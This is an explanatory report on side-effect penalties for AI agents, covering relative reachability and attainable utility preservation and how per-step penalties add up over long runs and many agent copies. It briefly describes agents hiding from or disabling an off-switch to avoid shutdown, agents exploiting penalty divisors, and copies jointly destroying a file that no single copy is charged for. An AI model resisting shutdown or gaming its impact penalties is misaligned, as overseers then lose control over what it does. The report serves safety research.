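# How side-effect penalties add up over many actions and many copies of an AI agent

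## What side-effect penalties charge an agent for

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world in ways its task did not call for. An agent is any program that acts repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, from a cleaning robot to a language model with access to a file system. The penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Designers can usually describe a task fairly well but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it, so they use a general penalty for changing things. The two best-known proposals are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP).

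Both penalties can apply to one action at a time, but the people who deploy an agent need to know about the whole run. Suppose an operator permits any action whose measured impact is below 0.001. If one agent takes 10,000 actions, or the operator starts 1,000 copies of it, and every action passes the check, how much can the world have changed by the end? Runs of this size already happen. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kimi's product page for *Agent Swarm*, which is sold commercially, advertises up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 workflow steps under one main agent.

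### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such case in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

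Amodei and colleagues had two reasons to hope for a general remedy for side effects. First, side effects are similar across tasks, so knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is there to paint or to clean. Second, a disruption is more likely to hurt than to help, because the state of a room often already reflects what people want from it.

Researchers describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, and it leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, say 1 for delivering the box and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward's weight for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives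 three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. One of its actions is the *no-op*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

### Baseline, deviation measure and coefficient

The idea of charging for impact as such, without a list of vases, took an early mathematical form in a paper that later authors usually cite by its 2017 release. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's objective as

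$$U = u - \mu R$$

where u is the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the weight of the one against the other. Their comparison was with a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. One of their measures of the difference used millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They wanted u to have a maximum and R to have none, so that no success at the task could pay for unlimited impact.

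R in this formula belongs to the AI's whole existence. The charge for each step came later, and the problem of adding up came with it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, lowered what the agent earns at every time step to

$$r - \beta\, d(s;\, s')$$

The agent's reward for this step is the task reward minus β times the distance between the current state and a comparison state, s′, called the *baseline*. The function d, which measures that distance, is the *deviation measure*. Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans found in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this form covers most proposals in the literature. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add a third ingredient not shown in the formula, a model of the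 world good enough to predict both states.

Three baselines recur:

- The starting state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The choice matters for behaviour, since some baselines give the agent a reason to block other people's changes or to undo its own work.

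The coefficient β sets how much weight the side-effect penalty has against the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues want a robot that walks around the vase but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette, so the penalty has to outweigh a few saved steps but not the value of the meal. Amodei and colleagues had also mentioned a limited "budget" of impact, which would cap impact rather than weigh it against reward.

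### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, this measure is at its maximum of 1, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore considered how hard it is to reach all states, not just the baseline.

They first define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

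$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps that the policy needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, lower the longer the trip takes, and 0 if no trip leads there. Setting γᵣ to 1 ignores travel time, so that in a world without chance only the possibility of arriving counts. Relative reachability is then

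$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average, over every state the world could be in, of how much harder that state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. A state that is no harder to reach counts as zero in the average.

Suppose a robot can walk anywhere in a room with a single vase, which is whole in half of the possible states and broken in the other half. With γᵣ = 1, the robot can reach every state before the vase breaks. Afterwards it can no longer reach any state with a whole vase. Reachability falls by 1 for half the states and by 0 for the rest, so the penalty is the average loss, 1/2. Pushing a chair that the robot can push back adds no penalty. With γᵣ below 1, pushing the chair adds a small penalty because some states are now a few steps further away.

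### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. Their agent carries a set of auxiliary rewards, goals that nobody asks it to pursue and that serve only to measure what it could still achieve. For each auxiliary reward the agent learns a Q-value, written Q(s, a): the total discounted reward it could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty for an action is

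$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The penalty starts with the absolute difference, for each auxiliary goal, between how well the agent could do after this action and how well it could do after one step of doing nothing (a no-op). Turner and colleagues add up these differences, divide by a scale, usually the sum of the no-op Q-values, and multiply by a coefficient λ. They then subtract the result from the task reward.

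Because AUP ignores the sign of a change, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. AUP includes gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. A robot that hides from the people who want to switch it off becomes better placed to pursue almost any goal, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize it for hiding.

The vase example shows both effects. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot can smash the vase at any step. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, and another gives 1 for every step on which it is broken. If the robot does nothing now, the whole-vase goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If it smashes the vase, it gets only the present step's reward of 1, a change of 9. The broken-vase goal is worth 9 if the robot smashes the vase now and 8.1 if it waits one step first, a change of 0.9.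 The total penalty is 9.9, and dividing by the scale of 18.1 gives about 0.55. Multiplying by λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, gives a final penalty of about 0.37 for smashing the vase. A two-step detour lowers the value of a delivery reward of 1 by at most 0.19, so the robot goes around the vase if we ignore the small penalties for walking.

Designers don't have to guess which goals matter. Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards by default and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

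### One agent, twenty steps

The experiments behind both measures were small. Krakovna and colleagues ran one agent at a time in gridworlds, which are small grids of squares, and gave it a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Their vase task lasts 20 steps. They state that computing relative reachability exactly is not tractable beyond gridworlds, because it requires the reachability between every pair of states. The agents in *Conservative Agency* could move in four directions or do nothing, and their episodes lasted at most 20 steps. A run of 10,000 actions is 500 times as long. The experiments were designed to show which designs lead to visibly bad behaviour, and they did not test how penalties add up over runs of that length.

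Lindner and colleagues point to follow-up work that applied AUP to more complex environments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to agents that see only part of the state. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) also draws on the idea that a side effect is a lost option. It considers cases where a language-model agent, just by reading something, rules out a change it will need to make later.

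### Three questions about the total

The claim that a penalty "limits impact" can mean at least three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

One question is whether the sum of the step penalties bounds the total impact, when both are calculated with the same deviation measure. Total impact is the difference between the world at the end of the run and the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing throughout. AUP's step penalties instead use the stepwise inaction baseline, which includes the effects of everything the agent has already done, so it is not obvious that ten thousand of these small differences add up to the large one. Even if they do, the bound may be worthless. A limit of 0.001 per action allows a sum of 10 over 10,000 actions, but relative reachability can never exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing.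 To guarantee a total below 0.01, the operator would have to set the limit at one millionth per action, which may leave the agent unable to do anything. The sum can also be much larger than the total impact. An agent that is penalized slightly each time it lifts a box and each time it puts the box down can accumulate a large total penalty and still leave the room as it was.

A penalty total can be added up correctly and still fail to track harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others give off poison. The system will choose a reaction that releases a small mass of mostly toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of oxygen, which keeps the measured total low but makes the outcome worse. Raising the penalty's coefficient only shuts the plant down. Naiff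 and Goel relay a more extreme case, in which an AI's actions shift the Earth very slightly and the shift grows over a billion years into a large change in the planets' orbits. A penalty based on displaced mass would count that change as far larger than killing every human being.

A limit that holds for one agent may not hold for a thousand copies of it, even if the measure is sound and the sums are correct. Suppose a file exists only as 1,000 backups, and each of 1,000 copies of an agent deletes a different one. Each copy calculates its penalty as though the other 999 copies were idle. In that calculation, 999 backups remain and the agent could restore the missing one from any of them, so the penalty under relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 is zero. None of the copies is penalized, even though together they have destroyed the file.

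Armstrong and Levinstein warned at the outset that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact even if none did alone. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, and called this a patch for one particular issue. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) instead gives the agents a joint penalty for the effects of their simultaneous actions. No agent can then work out its best course of action by itself, because its penalty depends on what the others do.

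## When the penalties for single steps bound the total

The total impact can't exceed the sum of the step penalties if designers judge every action by its effect on the same future moment, the end of the run. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which a direct route between two places is never longer than a route with stops on the way. The derivation below and the numerical examples without a named source are original, but a penalty of the required kind has existed since 2018.

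### From one action to a whole run

Suppose a run lasts T steps and nothing in the world happens by chance. Let h(k) be the state of the world at time T if the agent takes its first k actions and then does nothing for the remaining T − k steps. Then h(0) is the inaction baseline at the end of the run, h(T) is the world as the agent leaves it, and the distance between them is the total impact.

In the essay that introduced AUP, Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, imagines an agent that opens a door, walks across the room and sits down. With T = 3 the four states are:

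- h(0): the agent does nothing for three steps.
- h(1): it opens the door, then does nothing for two steps.
- h(2): it opens the door and walks across the room, then does nothing for one step.
- h(3): it opens the door, walks across the room and sits down.

Turner's penalty for opening the door compares h(0) with h(1). The penalty for walking compares h(1) with h(2), and the penalty for sitting down compares h(2) with h(3). In each pair, the agent behaves identically up to the action in question, then either takes that action or does nothing, and then waits until the end of the run. The simulated waiting is called an *inaction rollout*. This is the stepwise inaction baseline again, but measured at time T instead of right after the action.

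Write d for the deviation measure, so that the penalty for action k is d(h(k); h(k−1)). For the first two actions, the triangle inequality gives

$$d\big(h(2);h(0)\big) \le d\big(h(1);h(0)\big) + d\big(h(2);h(1)\big)$$

Adding the remaining actions one at a time gives

$$d\big(h(T);h(0)\big) \le \sum_{k=1}^{T} d\big(h(k);h(k-1)\big)$$

The left side is the total impact and the right side is the sum of the step penalties. The states in between usually never occur, since the agent doesn't stop for good after opening the door. The only requirement on these states is that the one that ends a comparison also starts the next.

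### Truncated and absolute differences

Relative reachability and AUP both compare long lists of values, one for each state or each auxiliary goal. If V is one of these values, action k changes it, as measured at time T, from V(h(k−1)) to V(h(k)). The loss from action k is V(h(k−1)) − V(h(k)), which is negative when the action raises V. The losses from all the actions add up to V(h(0)) − V(h(T)), because every value in between is added once and subtracted once.

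Krakovna and colleagues call relative reachability's rule, which ignores gains, the truncated difference, and AUP's rule, which charges for them too, the absolute difference. Here are three actions that take a value from 10 to 7:

| Action | Value at time T | Loss | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 → 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 9 → 9.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 9.5 → 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
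| Whole run | 10 → 7 | 3 | sum 3.5 | sum 4 |

Both sums are at least 3, and in general the penalties for single steps add up to at least the penalty for the net change. For absolute differences, this follows from |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|. For truncated differences, counting gains as zero instead of as negative losses can only raise the sum, so it is at least as large as the net loss, and it can't be negative. Adding up many values with fixed positive weights preserves the inequality. The truncated measure isn't strictly a distance, since going from 10 to 7 has a penalty of 3 and going from 7 to 10 has none, but the derivation doesn't require symmetry.

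The excess for a value depends on its total losses and its total gains. The truncated sum exceeds the net penalty by the smaller of these totals, and the absolute sum exceeds it by twice that. In the table, the gains are the smaller total, at 0.5, so the truncated sum is too high by 0.5 and the absolute sum by 1. If a value only falls or only rises, both sums equal the net penalty.

Under some natural-looking measures, the penalties for single steps can add up to less than the penalty for the whole change. If the penalty is the squared difference, ten losses of 0.1 are penalized 0.01 each, or 0.1 in total, while a single loss of 1 is penalized 1. An agent could then make almost any change with little total penalty by making it gradually.

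### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, h(k) is a probability distribution over end states. Turner's 2018 essay averages before comparing, so the penalty for each goal is the difference between the expected value if the agent acts and the expected value if it does nothing. Expected values cancel in the same way as fixed ones, so a bound still holds, but only for averages. Over many runs, the average sum of penalties is at least as large as the change in what the agent could achieve on average.

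A penalty on expected change still allows gambles. Suppose each of 1,000 actions independently raises or lowers some value by 0.01, with equal chances. The expected change from each action is zero, so every penalty is zero. But after all 1,000 actions, the value will typically be about 0.3 away from where inaction would have left it, because the typical size of the total change grows with the square root of the number of actions.

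Designers can penalize the gambles by simulating the action and the no-op with the same sequence of chance events, taking the difference within each simulated future, and averaging only at the end. With the chance events fixed, the world has no randomness left, so the original derivation applies. Under absolute differences, the 1,000 gambles now receive a total penalty of 10, and the average size of the total impact can't exceed the average sum of penalties. The impact in a single unlucky run can still exceed the average sum of penalties, but if that sum averages 0.01, the chance of a total impact above 0.1 is at most one in ten.

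Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each state under the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, rather than comparing individual futures, because in a chaotic world two simulated futures drift apart whatever the agent does. They knew of no working penalty of this type. Whether the penalties for single steps would bound the total depends on how designers measure the gap between two sets of probabilities. Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, satisfies the triangle inequality. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice in machine learning, does not. For example, if a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is shifted 1,000 times by 0.01, each shift has a divergence of 0.00005, so the sum is 0.05, but the divergence between the first curve and the last is 50.

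### Four conditions

The derivation needs more than a suitable measure. A penalty scheme also has to meet these conditions:

- All rollouts run to the same time T.
- The designers add up the penalties as they are, without discounting or rescaling them.
- The agent's model of the world is right.
- Only one agent acts, because copies can do together what none of them does alone.

The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested met the first condition only to a small extent. Each agent simulated its future up to time step 9, no matter when it acted. The comparisons for step 9 therefore form a chain, but an episode could run past that step.

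Dividing each penalty by the sum of no-op values breaks the second condition, because that sum changes as the agent acts. Suppose every action makes the agent 1% better at everything. Each penalty is then about 0.01, however capable the agent has already become. After 232 actions, the agent can achieve ten times as much as at the start. The penalties add up to 2.32, but the total change, measured on the starting scale, is 9. The sum of the rescaled penalties therefore reflects the proportional growth in the agent's abilities rather than the absolute change.

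Some divisors preserve the bound. The 2018 version divides each penalty by the smallest nonzero penalty calculated so far for a reference action, which is making one paperclip. Because this divisor never rises, later scaled penalties are at least as large as they would be with the first divisor, so their sum still bounds the total in units of the first paperclip's penalty.

Model errors also add up. If the agent underestimates each penalty by 0.0001, the sum over 10,000 steps is too low by 1, which is the whole range of relative reachability. Turner thought an agent with a terrible model was unlikely to have a large impact unless someone first put it near the means to have one. That seems right for an agent that is bad at everything, but it is less reassuring about a competent agent whose model has small errors in one direction. An agent that searches for actions with low penalties will also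 tend to find the ones whose penalties its model underestimates.

### What goes wrong without rollouts

Rollouts from every action to the end of a 10,000-step run take about 50 million simulated steps, even if each rollout is used in two comparisons. Measuring the difference immediately after each action would take much less computation. We write q(k) for the immediate penalty on action k.

The immediate penalties are enough if differences don't grow while the agent does nothing. Suppose that one step of inaction multiplies the difference between two states by at most L. A difference q(k) can then grow to at most L to the power T − k by the end of the run, so the bound becomes

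$$d\big(h(T);h(0)\big) \le \sum_{k=1}^{T} L^{\,T-k}\, q(k)$$

In a room where nothing moves by itself, L is 1 and the plain sum is a valid bound. If differences fade, as footprints on a beach do, L is below 1 and the plain sum is higher than necessary. If differences grow, as with a spreading fire or a debt at compound interest, L is above 1 and the plain sum can be too low.

Even slight growth matters over a long run. With L = 1.01, a difference that has 1,000 steps left to grow can become about 21,000 times as large. If the agent takes 1,000 actions with an immediate penalty of one millionth each, the plain sum is 0.001, but the weighted sum is about 2.1. That is more than the maximum of relative reachability, so the bound no longer excludes anything. Most of the weight falls on the early actions, so a fixed limit per action that suits the end of such a run is much too loose at the start.

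Sometimes no value of L is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break a few steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole and the agent can still take it off the belt, so the immediate penalty under relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 is zero, whatever the value of L. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent is never penalized for it. The penalty includes the loss only if it is computed using a rollout that runs until the vase breaks.

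An off-switch example from Turner and colleagues shows the same gap in AUP. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once makes this auxiliary goal worth 1/(1 − γ). After one no-op, the agent could still disable the switch at the second step, so the goal is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is only 1 less. If the rollout instead continues with no-ops until the agent shuts down, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the default γ = 0.996.

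Rollouts correct the penalties that were too low, but they create another problem in a world that amplifies small differences. With L = 1.01, an early action with an immediate effect of 0.0001 can have a rollout penalty as high as the measure allows. Lindner and colleagues predict that agents in chaotic environments will do nothing, since any action changes the future so much. Lowering the penalty's coefficient until the agent acts again doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty doesn't distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane that the agent caused. A better model makes the problem worse, because the agent then foresees more of the consequences of a small movement. Describing the world more coarsely helps a little, but changes in the weather affect coarse descriptions too.

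### Splitting an action into finer steps

*Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that an agent can't escape a summed penalty by cutting one large action into many small ones. Suppose designers switch from computing one penalty for every block of ten steps to computing one for every step. For each auxiliary goal, the triangle inequality makes the block's penalty at most the sum of the ten single-step penalties, so the finer division can't lower the total. The reference paperclip remains a single action, so the same is true of the scaled penalty.

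The argument applies to a limit on the sum of the penalties, not to a limit on each action. An operator who checks only single actions would never notice a large change made in small enough steps, but one who keeps a running total would.

Turner also assumes that the auxiliary goals keep their values when the length of a step changes, which designers have to arrange in practice. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that many learning algorithms assume steps of fixed duration, whereas physical systems run in continuous time, so designers have to choose how long each step lasts. The discount factor γ applies once per step. With γ = 0.996, the agent looks ahead roughly 250 steps, and if it takes ten times as many steps per second, those 250 steps cover a tenth of the time. Designers would have to raise γ to about 0.9996 to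 keep the same goals.

Even with the goals held fixed, the same behaviour can receive very different total penalties depending on how often the penalty is applied. Suppose a robot arm trembles while it holds a cup, making 100 movements a second, each of which changes the measure by 0.001 and reverses the one before. If the penalty is applied once per second, the total is zero, because the arm is always back where it was. If it is applied 100 times per second, the total grows by 0.1 every second, or 360 an hour. For an arm that moves steadily in one direction, so that each value only falls or only rises, the total is the same at either rate.

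Turner's essay leaves open whether a penalty should depend on step size. People had suggested that it shouldn't, and Turner found this intuitive, but wasn't sure that a penalty had to be independent of step size if finer steps can only make it stricter. Letting the agent finish its whole plan and penalizing only the overall difference would reduce the dependence. Turner objects that such a penalty isn't dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent may rate the rest of its plan differently once it is partway through. It would also bring back a familiar problem, in which an agent that has collected its reward for rescuing a vase could smash it to reduce the overall difference.

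### Paying for changes that cancel out

Penalising each action separately prevents that behaviour. Turner proves that no later action can reduce the total, because each action adds a penalty of zero or more. But the total also keeps growing when the agent's actions undo each other, as when it keeps lifting the box and putting it down.

Suppose a world has only two states, a switch that is on or off, and the measure is relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.98. Flipping the switch puts the old state one step away, so its reachability drops from 1 to 0.98. The new state becomes easier to reach, which counts as zero loss, so the average loss over the two states is 0.01. If the agent flips the switch 1,000 times, the penalties add up to 10, even though the switch ends where it started. Using absolute differences would double the total to 20, because the gain in reachability would count too.

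An operator can guarantee a total impact of at most 0.1 by capping the summed penalties at 0.1, but this cap stops the agent after ten flips. It would also restrict most useful work, which consists largely of actions that are later reversed, such as walking to a shelf and back, opening and closing a file, or picking up a tool and putting it down.

If designers subtract the penalty from the reward instead of capping it, they can lower the coefficient until long tasks become worthwhile again. But the coefficient multiplies every penalty equally. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for breaking a vase and 0.01 for each ordinary move. A detour that adds more than 50 moves then incurs a larger penalty than breaking the vase, whatever the coefficient, so the agent does better by taking the direct path and breaking the vase.

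Relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 avoids these penalties. In Krakovna and colleagues' conveyor belt task, the undiscounted, truncated measure gave no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because that action is reversible. The drawback is that an agent could also carry all the furniture out of a house and leave it on the lawn without a penalty, as long as it could still carry everything back. The bound would still hold, because the total impact by this measure is also zero.

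AUP has no equally clean setting of γ. Turner and colleagues found that low values of γ penalized the agent substantially just for moving, since the auxiliary values then depend heavily on its immediate surroundings. In their crate-pushing task, performance was best when γ was about 0.996 and fell closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

Excessive penalties can even make the outcome worse. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless the agent closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. With a rollout, opening the door incurs the penalty for the broken vase, say 0.5, and closing it does not reduce the total, so the agent already has little reason to close it. Under absolute differences, the agent has a reason to leave the door open, because closing it also changes the vase's future and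 adds another 0.5. The total penalty is 0.5 if the agent lets the vase break and 1 if it saves it. Both sums are valid upper bounds on the total impact, which is 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second.

A similar problem affects any plan that would be dangerous to abandon halfway. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. The rollout lets the agent take off but not prepare its landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a crash that the agent intends to avoid. They recommend rollouts in which the agent continues its current policy. In one of Turner's gridworlds, an agent had to cross the path of a dog without running it over. It put off the crossing until near the end of its plan, when stopping in the dog's way would no longer incur a penalty.

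An advantage of these penalties is that they also bound the effect of a run that ends early, since the distance from h(0) to h(k) is at most the sum of the first k penalties. If an operator switches the agent off after k actions, and being off has the same effect as doing nothing, then h(k) is the state that will result at time T. The bound therefore covers an interruption at any moment, including mid-jump. Rollouts that assumed a safe landing would give the jump a smaller penalty, but an agent that lost power in the air could then do more damage than the sum allowed for.

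## Choosing a measure that charges the hundredth effect like the first

A limit on the summed penalties is useful only if the deviation measure rises with the harm. If the measure barely rises while an agent destroys most of what people value, the triangle inequality still holds, but the limit protects very little. Designers can check for this by calculating the penalty for the same kind of damage the first, tenth and hundredth time it happens.

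In this example, a room contains 100 vases. At each time step the agent can break one vase or do nothing, and nobody can repair a broken vase. A state is the set of intact vases, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) states. Nothing else in the room changes, and travel time doesn't matter, so γᵣ is 1 for relative reachability and γ is close to 1 for AUP. The calculations for this room are original to this report.

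A penalty based on the difficulty of returning to the starting state reaches its maximum with the first break, so later breaks add nothing. With the stepwise inaction baseline, every break adds a penalty of 1, because each one makes the state just before it unreachable, but a single action that topples a shelf of fifty vases also adds only 1. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that a reward for reversibility treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike.

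### Relative reachability in a room of vases

Relative reachability was meant to fix this. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) require the penalty, measured relative to the starting state, to be higher after a second irreversible action than after the first. They tested this in a gridworld called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A route two moves longer pushes it to the side. On either route, the agent and the box can't both return to their starting positions, so the task requires one irreversible effect and the agent should avoid a second.

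The experimenters scored each run by its reward, minus 10 if the box ended up in a corner. The agent never saw this deduction. The careful route scored 43 and the careless route 35. Relative reachability produced the careful route for β from 0.05 to 2. A penalty for being unable to return to the start failed at every β, because it reached its maximum as soon as the box moved in any direction.

Box shows that relative reachability can still deter a second effect after a necessary first one. In the room of vases, however, the penalty shrinks with each break. Breaking the first vase adds 1/2, just as it does in a room with a single vase. The second break cuts off half of the remaining states and adds 1/4, the third adds 1/8, and so on. The tenth adds about a thousandth and the hundredth about 10⁻³⁰, and the total never reaches 1. Relative reachability still meets the 2018 requirement, because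 every break raises the total. It also passes a common test in which one of two vases is already broken and the agent should still walk around the other, but the shrinking penalty is easy to miss with only two vases.

Suppose β is 1 and each broken vase saves the agent moves worth 0.02. The penalty for the first break is then 25 times what the break saves. But if an accident has already destroyed five vases, the penalty for the sixth is only 0.016, so the agent will break it and all the rest. An agent that plans ahead will break all 100 vases even without an accident, because this saves 2 and the total penalty is just under 1. To prevent that, designers would have to raise β to about 2, which makes the penalty for the first vase 50 times what breaking it saves. With 1,000 vases, β would have to be about 20.

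### Random auxiliary goals

AUP with random auxiliary goals has the opposite problem. Turner and colleagues created each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, the agent's ability to pursue such a goal depends almost entirely on the best state it can still reach. If m vases are intact, it can reach 2ᵐ states, and the expected value of the best one is

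$$\frac{2^m}{2^m+1}$$

The first break halves the number of reachable states, but the best of 2⁹⁹ random values is almost as high as the best of 2¹⁰⁰. The expected penalty is about 10⁻³⁰, measured as value per time step before any rescaling. The penalties for the first 90 breaks add up to about a thousandth. The last break leaves the agent with one state instead of two, so the expected value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a penalty of 1/6.

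This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' finding that five random rewards were enough. Each of their gridworlds had one particular side effect to avoid, so the experiments could not show how heavily a long series of similar effects would be penalized.

If each vase has its own auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is intact, breaking a vase removes the whole value of one goal and doesn't affect the others. Each break then adds the same penalty, as long as designers don't rescale the penalties. The table uses the value of one intact vase as the unit for these goals.

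| Measure | 1st break | 2nd | 10th | 100th | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the starting state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | about 0 | just under 1 |
| AUP, random goals | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| AUP, one goal per vase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The same, divided by current ability | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 1 | 5.2 |

Each of these patterns fits some situation. A museum that owns a matching set of 100 vases loses most of the set's value with the first break. Someone who has 100 vases but needs only one for flowers loses nothing until the last one breaks. If the vases belong to 100 different people, every break does about the same harm. This last case is probably the closest match to an agent that works through thousands of files, accounts or customers.

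### Dividing by the agent's current ability

The last row of the table uses AUP's standard *scaling term*, which divides each penalty by the sum of the no-op Q-values. Turner and colleagues scaled the penalty because the units of an auxiliary reward are arbitrary. Multiplying the reward by ten makes every unscaled penalty ten times as large without changing the best way to pursue the reward. Dividing by the sum, which measures the agent's current ability to pursue its auxiliary rewards, cancels that factor. It also gives λ a similar meaning in different environments. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was exactly λ. With a reward of 1 for the goal, an agent with λ above 1 never reached it, whichever random auxiliary rewards the agent had.

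The drawback of this convenience is that the unit changes as the agent acts. In the room of vases, the divisor shrinks with every break, so the penalty for the first vase is a hundredth of the penalty for the last. When ability grows, the divisor grows too, so later gains of the same size receive smaller penalties, as in the earlier example of 1% growth. At 5% growth a step for 200 steps, the penalties total 10 while the agent's ability grows about 17,000-fold. The last step alone adds over 800 times the agent's starting ability, for the same penalty as the first. Losing 5% a step for 200 steps also brings a total penalty of 10, although the agent can never lose more than it had at the start.

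A cap on the scaled penalties still limits the total, but the limit is exponential. If the scaled penalties add up to P, and abilities don't change while the agent does nothing, the total change in the auxiliary values can be at most

$$e^P - 1$$

times the agent's starting ability. This follows because a scaled penalty of p can raise the divisor by a factor of at most 1 + p, which is never more than eᵖ. For P = 0.1 the bound is about 0.105, nearly the same as the plain sum. For P = 10 it is about 22,000. An operator who permits any action with a scaled penalty of up to 0.001 could see growth close to this bound after 10,000 actions.

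Designers can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor at the start of the run. They then have to choose a unit. They also have to scale the auxiliary goals sensibly relative to one another, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change their relative sizes.

### Penalizing gains in the agent's own power

A later revision of AUP, intended for far more capable agents, addresses the shrinking price of power in a different way. It drops the auxiliary goals and measures how much better the agent becomes at its own task, on the theory that agents mostly cause catastrophes by gaining power for their own ends. A clever agent might find a way to become powerful without changing its auxiliary values, but it can't become better at its task without becoming better at its task. The revision penalizes only gains, ignores the reward for the present step, and has a new divisor. Writing V for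 the most reward the agent could collect from a state onwards, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

where s_a and s_∅ are the states that follow the action and the no-op. The divisor is what the agent would lose by wasting one step. It replaces total ability because a very capable agent's total might hardly change, in percentage terms, even when it takes power away from people.

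This divisor creates a problem when the agent has to prepare for a later reward. Suppose neither the best action nor the no-op earns anything immediately. The divisor is then γ times the gain from the best action, so the penalty for that action is always λ/γ, however large the gain. In the example of 5% growth, if the agent always takes the best action and earns no reward until the end, the penalty over 200 steps is about 200λ. But 200 ordinary steps towards a distant goal would get the same penalty. The total depends on how often the agent takes the best action, rather than on how much power it gains. The penalty also discourages ordinary planning, since any preparation makes the agent better able to earn reward later.

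An agent could also exploit the divisor by creating a moment when it would lose a great deal by doing nothing. The divisor would then be large, so the agent would receive a smaller penalty for other useful gains.

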